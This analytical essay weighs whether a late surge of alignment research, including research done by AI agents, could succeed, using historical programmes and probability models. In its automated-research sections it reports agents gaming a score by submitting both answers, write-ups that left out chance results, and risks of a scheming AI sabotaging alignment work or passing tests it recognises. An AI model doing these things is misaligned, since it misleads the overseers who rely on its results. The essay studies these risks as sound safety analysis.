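People remember these three programmes because they worked. A fairer sample would include the American "war on cancer", which President Nixon began by signing the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Campaigners had called for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main government funder, rose from about $233 million in 1971 to $379 million in 1972 and $762 million in 1976. It grew by a factor of 1.6 in the first year and by an average factor of 1.27 a year over the five years, or about 1.19 a year after inflation.

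There was no cure by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because of research the extra money helped fund. In 1971 scientists didn't know that healthy human cells carry genes that can turn them cancerous. More money could pay for more laboratories, but nobody knew which experiments would lead to a cure.

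Energy research is a clearer example of a crash programme than cancer research, which may have grown too slowly to count as one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the first two projects with the government's response to the oil shortages of the 1970s. At its peak, from 1975 to 1980, energy research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars. This matched Apollo's yearly average, though the report counts Apollo's costs more narrowly than Dreier does. By 2008 total spending on energy research had reached $118 billion, more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project, yet most observers considered the programme less successful.

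The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference mainly to goals and customers. The bomb and the Moon landing were each a single, concrete goal, and the government would use the results. Energy research had to diversify supplies, protect the environment and produce something companies could sell at a profit, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The urgency also faded. Oil prices had fallen sharply by 1986, and the government closed a corporation it had set up six years earlier to support synthetic fuels.

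### How well the comparison fits alignment

The goal of alignment research is less clear than building a bomb or landing on the Moon. Nguyen and Barnett's dispute with their critics shows that researchers disagree even about which work counts. A surge could still concentrate on narrower goals, such as getting one company's next model to report its own mistakes honestly, but meeting many such goals might not solve alignment.

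Checking whether alignment work has succeeded is a more serious problem. In Pfizer's main trial, 162 people who received a placebo caught Covid-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. No such trial exists for an AI system more capable than its testers. Such a system might behave well only because it recognises the test. Researchers can test methods on weaker systems, which helps to the extent that the results carry over to more capable ones.

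Governments have provided little money so far, though AI companies and the new donors may be rich enough to make up for it. But they lack the government's legal powers. During the war, officials could send job applicants to the Manhattan Project before they heard any other offer, and forced companies to release machinists despite their protests, even when those companies had urgent war work of their own. Nobody can force an AI company to release its engineers for alignment research. Alignment methods also help only if companies adopt them, so a method that makes models slower or more expensive could fail as some energy technologies did.

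The comparison works best for the supply of experienced people. Thousands of engineers already train and study large models, just as thousands of people already knew physics, rockets or vaccines before the earlier programmes began. But most of the AI engineers work on making AI more capable. In 2026, capabilities research is the programme that most resembles the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which were also races to build a powerful technology before a rival did.

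Some planners also knew much better than others how much work lay ahead. NASA first estimated that Apollo would cost about $20 billion through the end of the decade, and by Dreier's figures it had spent $21.8 billion by June 1969. The early estimate for the atomic bomb was $148 million, about what the research and Los Alamos alone ended up costing. The factories brought the whole project to $2.2 billion, fifteen times the estimate. Estimates of the effort that alignment requires span a much wider range than that, and alignment research has no wartime budget to cover a fifteenfold error.

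The effect of a late surge probably depends most on how much of the science already exists. Christiano expects many of today's techniques to carry over to more capable systems, so he can hope that alignment is where coronavirus vaccines were in 2019. Soares thinks the field still lacks the right concepts, which would put it closer to cancer research in 1971. In that case, a surge would produce much useful work but would not solve alignment before transformative AI arrives.

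The timing of the three successes is discouraging too:

| | From first warning to decision | From decision to result | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 2 to 3 years, from scientists' warnings in 1939 | 3.5 years | 3 years on fission, about 20 on the nucleus |
| Apollo | 3.6 years, from the first Soviet satellite | 8.2 years | About 19 years of large ballistic missiles |
| Covid-19 vaccines | 4 months, from the genome to Operation Warp Speed | 7 months | 30 years on mRNA, 17 on coronaviruses since SARS |

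If the warning period before transformative AI lasts a year or two, as Yudkowsky suggested, only the vaccine programme was fast enough to finish in time. It was also the only one of the three in which the danger had already arrived, which is probably why governments acted within months. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed more than 1.8 million people, according to official counts. The vaccines still saved millions, because a late vaccine works on people who haven't yet caught the virus. But an alignment method that came eleven months after transformative AI might be no use if the system could already resist correction.

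## Research done by AI systems

Past crash programmes depended on finding people who already knew the subject. A surge in alignment research might depend on this less, because AI systems can already do some of the research. Once AI systems do a lot of a field's research, the number of human researchers no longer measures how much research the field is doing.

OpenAI may have reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for every day of human work. Before June the ratio was below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year.

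Counting each agent-day as a human day would imply that agents quadrupled OpenAI's research effort, which is surely an overestimate. Agents did very little high-level planning. Humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks agents completed that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

### Speeding up part of a job

Suppose AI can do a share f of a job, measured by the time that share used to take, and does it s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

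1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 0.8 and s is 10, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast. The steps that only people can do take 20 of those hours, and the other steps take 8.

| Share AI can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

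Amdahl's law applies here too, with people as the slow step. When AI can do 80 per cent of the work, making the AI ten times faster helps less than raising that share to 95 per cent. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if researchers spent half their time on work other than coding that they can't skip, even instant coding could at most double their output. Running more agents in parallel doesn't avoid the limit, because a researcher who must still spend 20 hours on a project that used to take 100 can finish at most five times as many projects.

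The formula also assumes that the human part of the job stays the same size. If people needed another 20 hours to check the AI's work, the 100-hour project would take 48 hours, and the gain would fall from 3.6 to 2.1.

Nobody has a good estimate of f for a whole research field. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each, but the ratings are its own judgement. We can get a rough figure for f from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. If AI did its share of the work ten times as fast and caused all the acceleration, a doubling would put f at about 56 per cent, with a range of 26 to 74 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic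 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

### Tests of research ability in 2026

AI looks strongest at research when someone else has chosen the problem and supplied a way to score the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model being tested described each experiment and a separate AI coder ran it, so that the test measured judgement more than programming. Each of the eight tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one specialised processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

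Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than those best attempts to reach the same quality (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 a run on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. The models also relied on having a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

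In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 processor-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing and Sol's left it out, so a person would have had to check everything.

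In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a still more open task. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

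Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. But the failures match those that Owen and Bye found, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models have appeared since, so these results are better evidence of which parts of research AI does worst than of how long those weaknesses will last.

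### Results on alignment itself

Anthropic has directly tested AI labour on alignment problems. In one experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

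Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23, while nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The best method also worked on new kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on a full-sized Claude model, they found no improvement beyond noise.

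Some agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, they found the correct label for a question by submitting both possible answers and checking which one raised the score. Agents that chose their own research directions soon converged on a few, and did worse than agents that started from different ones. Copies of one model may therefore duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower the returns exponent.

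*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a second experiment, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents found a method for each. The improvements held up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which safety researchers had proposed ideas.

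Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The 28 researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting processors for the experiments, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a longer version of the study, cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

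Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. AI was still weak at this in late 2026. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also have trouble telling which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The researchers had discussed their disagreements first, which the models couldn't do, so the real gap may be smaller.

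f seems high for alignment problems that already have a reliable score, but it still seems low for deciding what to score and what a good score would prove.

### The plan to automate alignment

OpenAI adopted the best-known version of the plan in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the team meant to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but dissolved the team after less than a year. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

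The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a fuller case for the plan. Carlsmith argues that making superintelligent systems safe may take more skilled work, done faster, than people can supply, and that AI systems could supply it if people can trust and check what they do. Carlsmith proposes starting with experimental research, because people can judge it much as they judge other science. The results could then help people learn to oversee conceptual research, where they agree less about what counts as good work. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways. AI systems might sabotage the research, people might be unable to evaluate it, or developers might not give it enough time and computing power.

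OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this system could also work on alignment. It acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that alignment may not keep pace.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that AI systems of nearly genius level might contribute millions of researcher-years in only a few years, with people doing the planning, supervision and checking. Three thousand people working for three years supply 9,000 researcher-years. By the speed-up formula, the field could complete a million researcher-years in that time only if people did less than 1 per cent of the work, and planning and checking would probably take far more than that.

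### Errors that nobody catches

A misaligned AI doing alignment research might hide problems in its successor or make harmful methods look sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. The plan works only if people can first confirm that the initial system isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own.

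One argument against relying on AI systems to do alignment research is that the plan could fail even if the systems aren't deliberately sabotaging the work. Alignment research involves judgements that have no clear test of success and that people tend to get wrong, such as whether an honesty test on today's models is evidence about a much more capable one. If developers train AI to produce research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

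The errors may also be correlated, because copies of one AI share the same training. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of scheming, and ten studies all suggest it isn't. Each study would always give this result for a safe system, and would give it half the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, the remaining chance of scheming is about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would all give the reassuring result even for a scheming system. The remaining chance is then about 9 per cent.

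Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same weaknesses. In alignment, there may be no chance to correct a mistake after release. Chen and colleagues think it is fairly safe to automate research on fixing the faults they studied, because a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. That is reasonable for those faults, but the cheating in the weak-to-strong experiment shows that an agent can reach a high score without solving the problem. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward, both of which still have unsolved problems. One is to train AI on tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can assess.

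### AI labour for capabilities research

AI companies can also use AI labour to build more capable systems, which brings transformative AI closer. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives companies a strong reason to remove people from the process.

If capabilities research alone determines when transformative AI arrives, the effect of AI labour on how much alignment research is done beforehand depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. Suppose that transformative AI is ten years away at today's pace, and that AI can do 90 per cent of capabilities research but only 60 per cent of alignment research, in both cases ten times as fast. Capabilities research speeds up 5.3-fold, so transformative AI arrives in 1.9 years. Alignment research speeds up only 2.2-fold, so in that time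 the field does about four years' work at today's pace, compared with the ten years' work it would have done without AI labour.

A gap in that direction is likely because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. A shortage of processors might narrow the gap, since capabilities research often needs very large experiments. But researchers already expect faster progress to bring the deadline forward. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

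Companies could offset the gap by reserving AI labour for alignment. OpenAI doesn't report how much of its agents' work goes to alignment. One episode suggests that without a firm rule, spare computing power goes to whatever research is ready to use it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, one kind of training was using 59 per cent less computing power for Astra-class models, but other models had taken up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power.

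### A surge made of copies

Expanding the human workforce requires recruiting and training people, whereas a company with one AI system able to do alignment research can run thousands of copies within weeks. Wen and colleagues paid $22 an hour for each agent and its experiments. At that rate, $1 billion would buy about 23,000 working years, nearly forty times as many as the field's technical staff worked in 2025. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* is that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. If one in a million of them worked on alignment, they would outnumber the field's human researchers by more than two to one, although cheap models might not be able to do the work.

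A surge of copies would still need somebody to assign the computing power to alignment. It would also come late, since an AI that can carry out whole research projects is probably not far from transformative AI itself. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment for the last two years before the deadline. AI can do half of their work until the final three months and 95 per cent after that, always ten times as fast:

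| Period | Speed-up | Equivalent researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| First 21 months | 1.8 | 3,200 |
| Last 3 months | 6.9 | 1,700 |
| Total | | 4,900 |

Without AI labour the total would be 2,000. With it, about a third of the work is done in the last three months, an eighth of the total time, and would be lost if transformative AI came three months early. If people could keep up with the checking, a three-month pause at the end would add another 1,700 researcher-years' worth of work, compared with about 450 for a pause at the start.

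## How much the probability of finishing depends on the trajectory

An extra thousand researcher-years might matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much work alignment needs and how much the field would have done anyway. To isolate the effect of the trajectory, the four paths below start from the same 600 technical staff and the same 3,150 researcher-years of past work. These are McAleese's rounded 2025 count and the past total that steady growth of 21 per cent a year implies. The paths leave out AI labour, and they are illustrations, not forecasts. The figures are the researcher-years added before transformative AI arrives:

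| Path | Arrival in 2 years | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1,200 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Growth of 21% a year | 1,460 | 5,020 | 18,000 |
| Growth of 50% a year | 1,850 | 9,760 | 83,900 |
| Growth of 21% a year, with ten times the staff in the last year | 8,660 | 17,800 | 51,100 |

The growth rate hardly matters over two years. A field that grows by 50 per cent a year does only 650 more researcher-years of work than one that doesn't grow, whereas the surge adds 7,200. The growth rate matters most over ten years, when growth of 50 per cent a year produces 14 times as much work as no growth and overtakes the surge because it has time to compound.

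Both fast paths are hard to believe. Ten years of 50 per cent growth would require about 35,000 researchers, nearly as many people as NASA employed in 1966. In the five-year surge, about 1,300 researchers would become 13,000 almost at once, while the NASA group that designed the Apollo spacecraft only doubled each year. A human workforce almost certainly wouldn't grow that fast, though copies of an AI system might.

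### Turning work into probabilities

Suppose that required effort is equally likely to lie in any doubling between the 3,150 researcher-years already done and about 320 times that, or roughly a million. The probability of finishing is then

ln(cumulative effort / 3,150) / ln(320)

With 21 per cent growth, cumulative effort after five years is 8,170 researcher-years, or 2.59 times the starting total. The logarithm of 2.59 is 0.95 and the logarithm of 320 is 5.77, so the probability is 17 per cent. The other paths give:

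| Path | Arrival in 2 years | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Growth of 21% a year | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| Growth of 50% a year | 8% | 24% | 58% |
| Growth of 21% a year, with a tenfold last year | 23% | 33% | 49% |

Each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the probability of finishing, so the probabilities differ much less across trajectories than the amounts of work do. Over five years, the surge adds nearly six times as many researcher-years as no growth does, but makes finishing less than three times as likely.

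The surge adds 16 percentage points to the probability of finishing, no matter when transformative AI arrives. If growth before the surge is steady, the last year always accounts for the same share of all the work ever done, so multiplying that year's work by ten makes the total about 2.6 times as large. If staff only doubled in the last year, the gain would be 3 points.

The trajectory also changes how much difference one funder can make. Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the doubling rule, shows that the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. In the five-year case, paying for another 100 researcher-years raises the probability of finishing by 0.28 percentage points if the field doesn't grow, but by only 0.08 if there is a surge. So a funder who is unsure whether a surge will happen has some reason to act as if it won't.

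*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a forum post, notes that the same logarithmic pattern follows if a problem stays equally important and tractable as resources grow. With a single estimate of the required effort, the probability of finishing instead jumps from zero to one when total effort reaches that estimate. If alignment took exactly 10,000 researcher-years, five years of 21 per cent growth would certainly be too little, and five years of 50 per cent growth would certainly be enough.

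### If extra people add less

These probabilities assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. The next table repeats the five-year case with lower returns exponents. It assumes that the required progress is between 1 and 320 times the progress so far, with each doubling in that range equally likely.

| Returns exponent | No growth | 21% growth | 50% growth | 21% growth with a tenfold last year |
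|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

If the rate of progress scales with headcount to the power of 0.3, the choice of trajectory hardly matters. Five years of 50 per cent growth give the field 7.6 times as many people, but they make progress only 1.8 times as fast as today's staff. Having ten times as many people in the last year only doubles that year's progress.

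The field's progress so far also equals more than 17 years' worth at today's rate, compared with about five when the exponent is 1. Five more years on any of the four paths would therefore add only 29 to 40 per cent to that total.

The lower exponent also makes the problem harder overall, which is why every probability in the bottom row is small. Working at a constant rate, 600 people would need about 1,700 years to finish a problem at the top of the range with an exponent of 1, and about 5,600 years with an exponent of 0.3. Shrinking the range to compensate would raise all four probabilities in the same proportion, so the surge would still be only 1.35 times as likely to succeed as no growth, compared with 2.8 times at an exponent of 1.

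The evidence supports an exponent between 0.4 and 0.75 for gradual growth, so the middle rows are probably the most realistic for the first three paths. The surge should have a lower exponent, so it could easily give no better chance of finishing than 50 per cent growth.

### Other beliefs about difficulty

Someone who knew nothing about the scale of the problem could use a Pareto distribution, which Cotton-Barratt derives from complete ignorance plus the fact that the work so far hasn't been enough. It has no upper limit. The probability of finishing is

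1 − (3,150 / cumulative effort)^α

where α determines how quickly large values become unlikely. There is no obvious way to choose α, and 0.2 serves here only because it makes the next researcher-year about as valuable as in the first calculation.

Someone else might think they know roughly how hard alignment is. Dearnaley guessed that the field was about 10 per cent of the way to a solution. A person who broadly agreed might spread the required total evenly over the doublings between 5 and 20 times the work done so far. With a returns exponent of 1, the probabilities of finishing within ten years are:

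| Belief about required effort | No growth | 21% growth | 50% growth | 21% growth with a tenfold last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubling from 1 to 320 times work so far | 18% | 33% | 58% | 49% |
| Pareto distribution, α = 0.2 | 19% | 32% | 49% | 43% |
| Any doubling from 5 to 20 times work so far | 0% | 21% | 100% | 89% |

The two broad distributions give similar results. Under the narrow one, the probability of finishing depends almost entirely on the trajectory, because the field either gets past the range or doesn't reach it. If transformative AI arrived after five years instead, only the surge would give any chance of finishing, at 20 per cent.

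A narrow range isn't necessarily overconfident. Cotton-Barratt points out that the doubling rule fails when part of a job is large and predictable. Nobody could have vaccinated billions of people for $2 million, so going from $1 million to $2 million would have barely changed the chance of success. If alignment needs, say, 15,000 researcher-years of routine testing on top of any new ideas, small fields have no chance of finishing. The trajectory therefore matters most to people who think they know how hard the problem is, and their estimates of completion are also the most fragile.

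### When research lowers the risk gradually

All these calculations treat alignment as either finished or not. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that research reduces the danger gradually. It models the last 18 months before AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Each month carries some risk of an irreversible loss of control, and the knowledge gained from safety research reduces that risk in every later month. If H is the sum of these monthly risks, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

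One of Gan's comparisons holds the arrival date fixed. The company diverts computing power from its customers to extra safety research and leaves capabilities research unchanged. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 per cent if it was originally 75 per cent, and to 14 per cent if it was originally 25 per cent. H falls by nearly half in both cases, but the reduction in percentage points is about twice as large when the original probability is 75 per cent.

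The gain is large even though extra effort has sharply diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Quadrupling that share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, about what an exponent of 0.3 would give. But the model also assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces later risk by 64 per cent, so even a modest speed-up reduces risk a lot.

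A low exponent alone therefore doesn't make the trajectory unimportant. In the five-year table, the differences nearly vanish because the low exponent is paired with the belief that alignment may require hundreds of times the progress made so far. Gan took the risk figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Gan's model also favours early work over a late surge. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against the risks of all 18 months, while knowledge gained in the last month protects only against the risks that remain. A threshold model leaves this out because its result depends only on whether the work is finished by the deadline.

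### Cook and Corlouer's model of spending

Cook and Corlouer built the most detailed model of the trajectory for a funder. A single funder controls all the money for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. Let M be the funder's money, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence. Let u and v be yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. With the model's default values filled in, the three stocks change as follows:

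dM/dt = rM − u − v

dR/dt = u^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c v^0.2 I^0.3 − 0.25I

Savings grow at the rate r, which starts at 20 per cent a year and falls towards 8.5 per cent. The returns exponent for research spending is 0.3. Existing research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence would halve in under three years without new spending, but it is easier to gain for people who already have some. The factor c falls over time as more people compete to influence AI developers.

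Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness:

S = (γR^0.3 + (1 − γ)I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

where γ is the weight on research. Plenty of one makes up only partly for a lack of the other. The probability of a good outcome if AGI arrives then is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness at which the chance of success is 50 per cent, and l determines how steeply the curve rises. The model averages Q over the possible arrival dates, discounting later successes by 2 per cent a year to allow for other catastrophes. It then searches for the spending plan with the highest value.

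The starting sum is $4 billion. Changing it changes the value of the best plan, where a value of 1 would mean certain and immediate success:

| Starting money | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1% of $4 billion | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.32 |
| 150% | 0.39 |
| 1,000% | 0.67 |

Ten times the money roughly doubles the value, and a tenth of the money cuts it by 71 per cent. These effects are far larger than in the calculation that used the same exponent with a very wide range of difficulty, mainly because of the S-shaped curve. The curve has a similar effect to the narrow range of required effort, because a moderate gain in preparedness can move the funder from the flat bottom onto the steep part. Going from 1 to 10 per cent of the money is more than three doublings but adds only 0.05, whereas the single doubling from 50 to 100 per cent adds 0.10.

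The timing of spending matters too. Cook and Corlouer compared the best plan with one that always spends 4 per cent of the money a year, half on research and half on influence. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25, 10 or 4 per cent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The figures show how much better the best plan did:

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
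| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The timing of spending matters most when AGI is near, whereas growth in staff matters least then. A funder can spend savings immediately, but a field can't hire people it hasn't trained. A funder who spends 4 per cent a year and expects AGI within a decade will probably still have most of the money when it arrives. In the hard case, no spending plan makes the probability of finishing high, so the choice of plan matters less.

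Most of these results assume no warning before AGI. When Cook and Corlouer added six months in which funders know that AGI is coming and spend 10 per cent of their money, the value rose by 36 per cent. With a year of warning and 20 per cent of the money spent in that time, it rose by 56 per cent. They also found that a warning makes it worth spending more beforehand, perhaps because existing research helps last-minute researchers work faster.

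Very little of this gain can come from the size of the late surge, so the result supports a surge less strongly than it appears to. Cook and Corlouer expected only a few skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, to have the access needed for useful research at that stage. They set the research exponent for the warning period at 0.05, so ten times the money would produce only 12 per cent more research. Part of the gain may come from extra time, since the warning begins on the date when AGI would otherwise have arrived.

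The different exponents also make the estimated productivity of spending depend on the units used. Suppose a funder spends $400 million a year on research. Leaving aside the effect of existing research, this spending is 4.5 times less productive during the warning period than before it if measured in millions of dollars, but 141 times less productive if measured in dollars. The choice of units wouldn't change how useful a real surge is, so the 36 and 56 per cent are best read as evidence that warning time helps, not as estimates of how much.

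Cook and Corlouer acknowledge other limits. They think the worst is that the model has no proper place for outsiders' research, such as work at universities. One can ignore this research if there is little of it, but if there is a great deal, the funder's own plan hardly matters. This is a bigger limitation now that AI companies do much of the alignment research themselves.

The model also holds returns constant over time, assumes that spending can't delay AGI, and treats alignment research as independent of advances in AI. Cook reported thinking about each of its roughly 40 adjustable numbers for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". One input was soon out of date, because about half of the wealth behind the $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after the model appeared. In the table above, halving the money reduces the value from 0.32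 to 0.22, which suggests how much this loss mattered.

### Dickens's models

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) used a simpler model that is closer to the idea of required effort. Dickens assumed that AGI is safe if total research spending has passed an unknown threshold by the time AGI arrives, and that otherwise everyone dies. Both the threshold and the arrival date follow log-normal distributions. Once a decade, donors decide how much to spend on research and how much to invest.

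The best plan spends at most 3 per cent of the money a year if the median arrival date for AGI is about 2050, and 5 per cent if the median is ten years away. In both models, the best plan spends faster when AGI is nearer, but Cook and Corlouer's best plans spend up to 35 per cent a year.

Some of the gap arises because donors in Dickens's model can spend leftover money on other good causes after a safe AGI arrives. An earlier version that gave leftover money no value led to much higher spending. Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale, which removes a major disadvantage of a late surge. With an exponent of 0.3, by contrast, spending all the money at once wastes most of it.

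When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens tried the same model with recruitment as the investment. With 1 per cent of the labour the field needed, a 20 per cent annual return on recruitment and a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050. This is the extreme form of Ord's advice to build the field first, and in half of all cases AGI would arrive before anyone had started the research. Dickens offered this as a quick example, and it leaves out everything a field learns by doing research.

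*Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020) had already explored the effect of outsiders' spending, which Cook and Corlouer struggled with. In the simplest model, waiting to give looks better if nobody else works on the problem and the movement doesn't grow. The case for giving now gets stronger the more other people's spending is likely to grow, because a donation is a larger share of the total while the total is small. This agrees with the example in which another 100 researcher-years were worth more than three times as much without a surge.

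A third model, from Dickens (2026), *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, applies to individual donors. Dickens starts from the view that early donations can have compounding effects but later ones benefit from better information, so a donor might reasonably give the same amount every year until the deadline. If the deadline is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor gives half the money at the five-year pace and half at the ten-year pace, which comes to 15 per cent of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. If the median deadline is seven years away, the donor starts by giving around 20 per cent.

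So someone who would prefer to give the same amount every year, but doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive, ends up giving less each year than the year before. A field that grows every year instead leaves most of its work for later years, and transformative AI may arrive before then.

### When the trajectory and the date move together

A simulation might draw an arrival date and a trajectory from separate distributions, then calculate whether the field finishes. This is correct only if the date and the trajectory are independent. They are not independent when the trajectory includes a late surge, because the surge is a response to the date.

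Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in two, five or ten years. If staff always rise tenfold in the last year, the earlier probabilities average 35 per cent. But an arrival in two years might be too sudden for anyone to respond. Without a surge in that case, the field's chance of finishing in two years falls from 23 to 7 per cent, which lowers the average to 30 per cent. The average changes by only five points, but someone who used the simulation to decide how worried to be about an early arrival would be badly misled.

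Cook and Corlouer's model has the same weakness. If a user turns the warning on, it lasts the same length of time no matter when AGI arrives. If half of all arrivals came without warning, the same spending plan would gain only about half as much, or roughly 18 per cent for a six-month warning.

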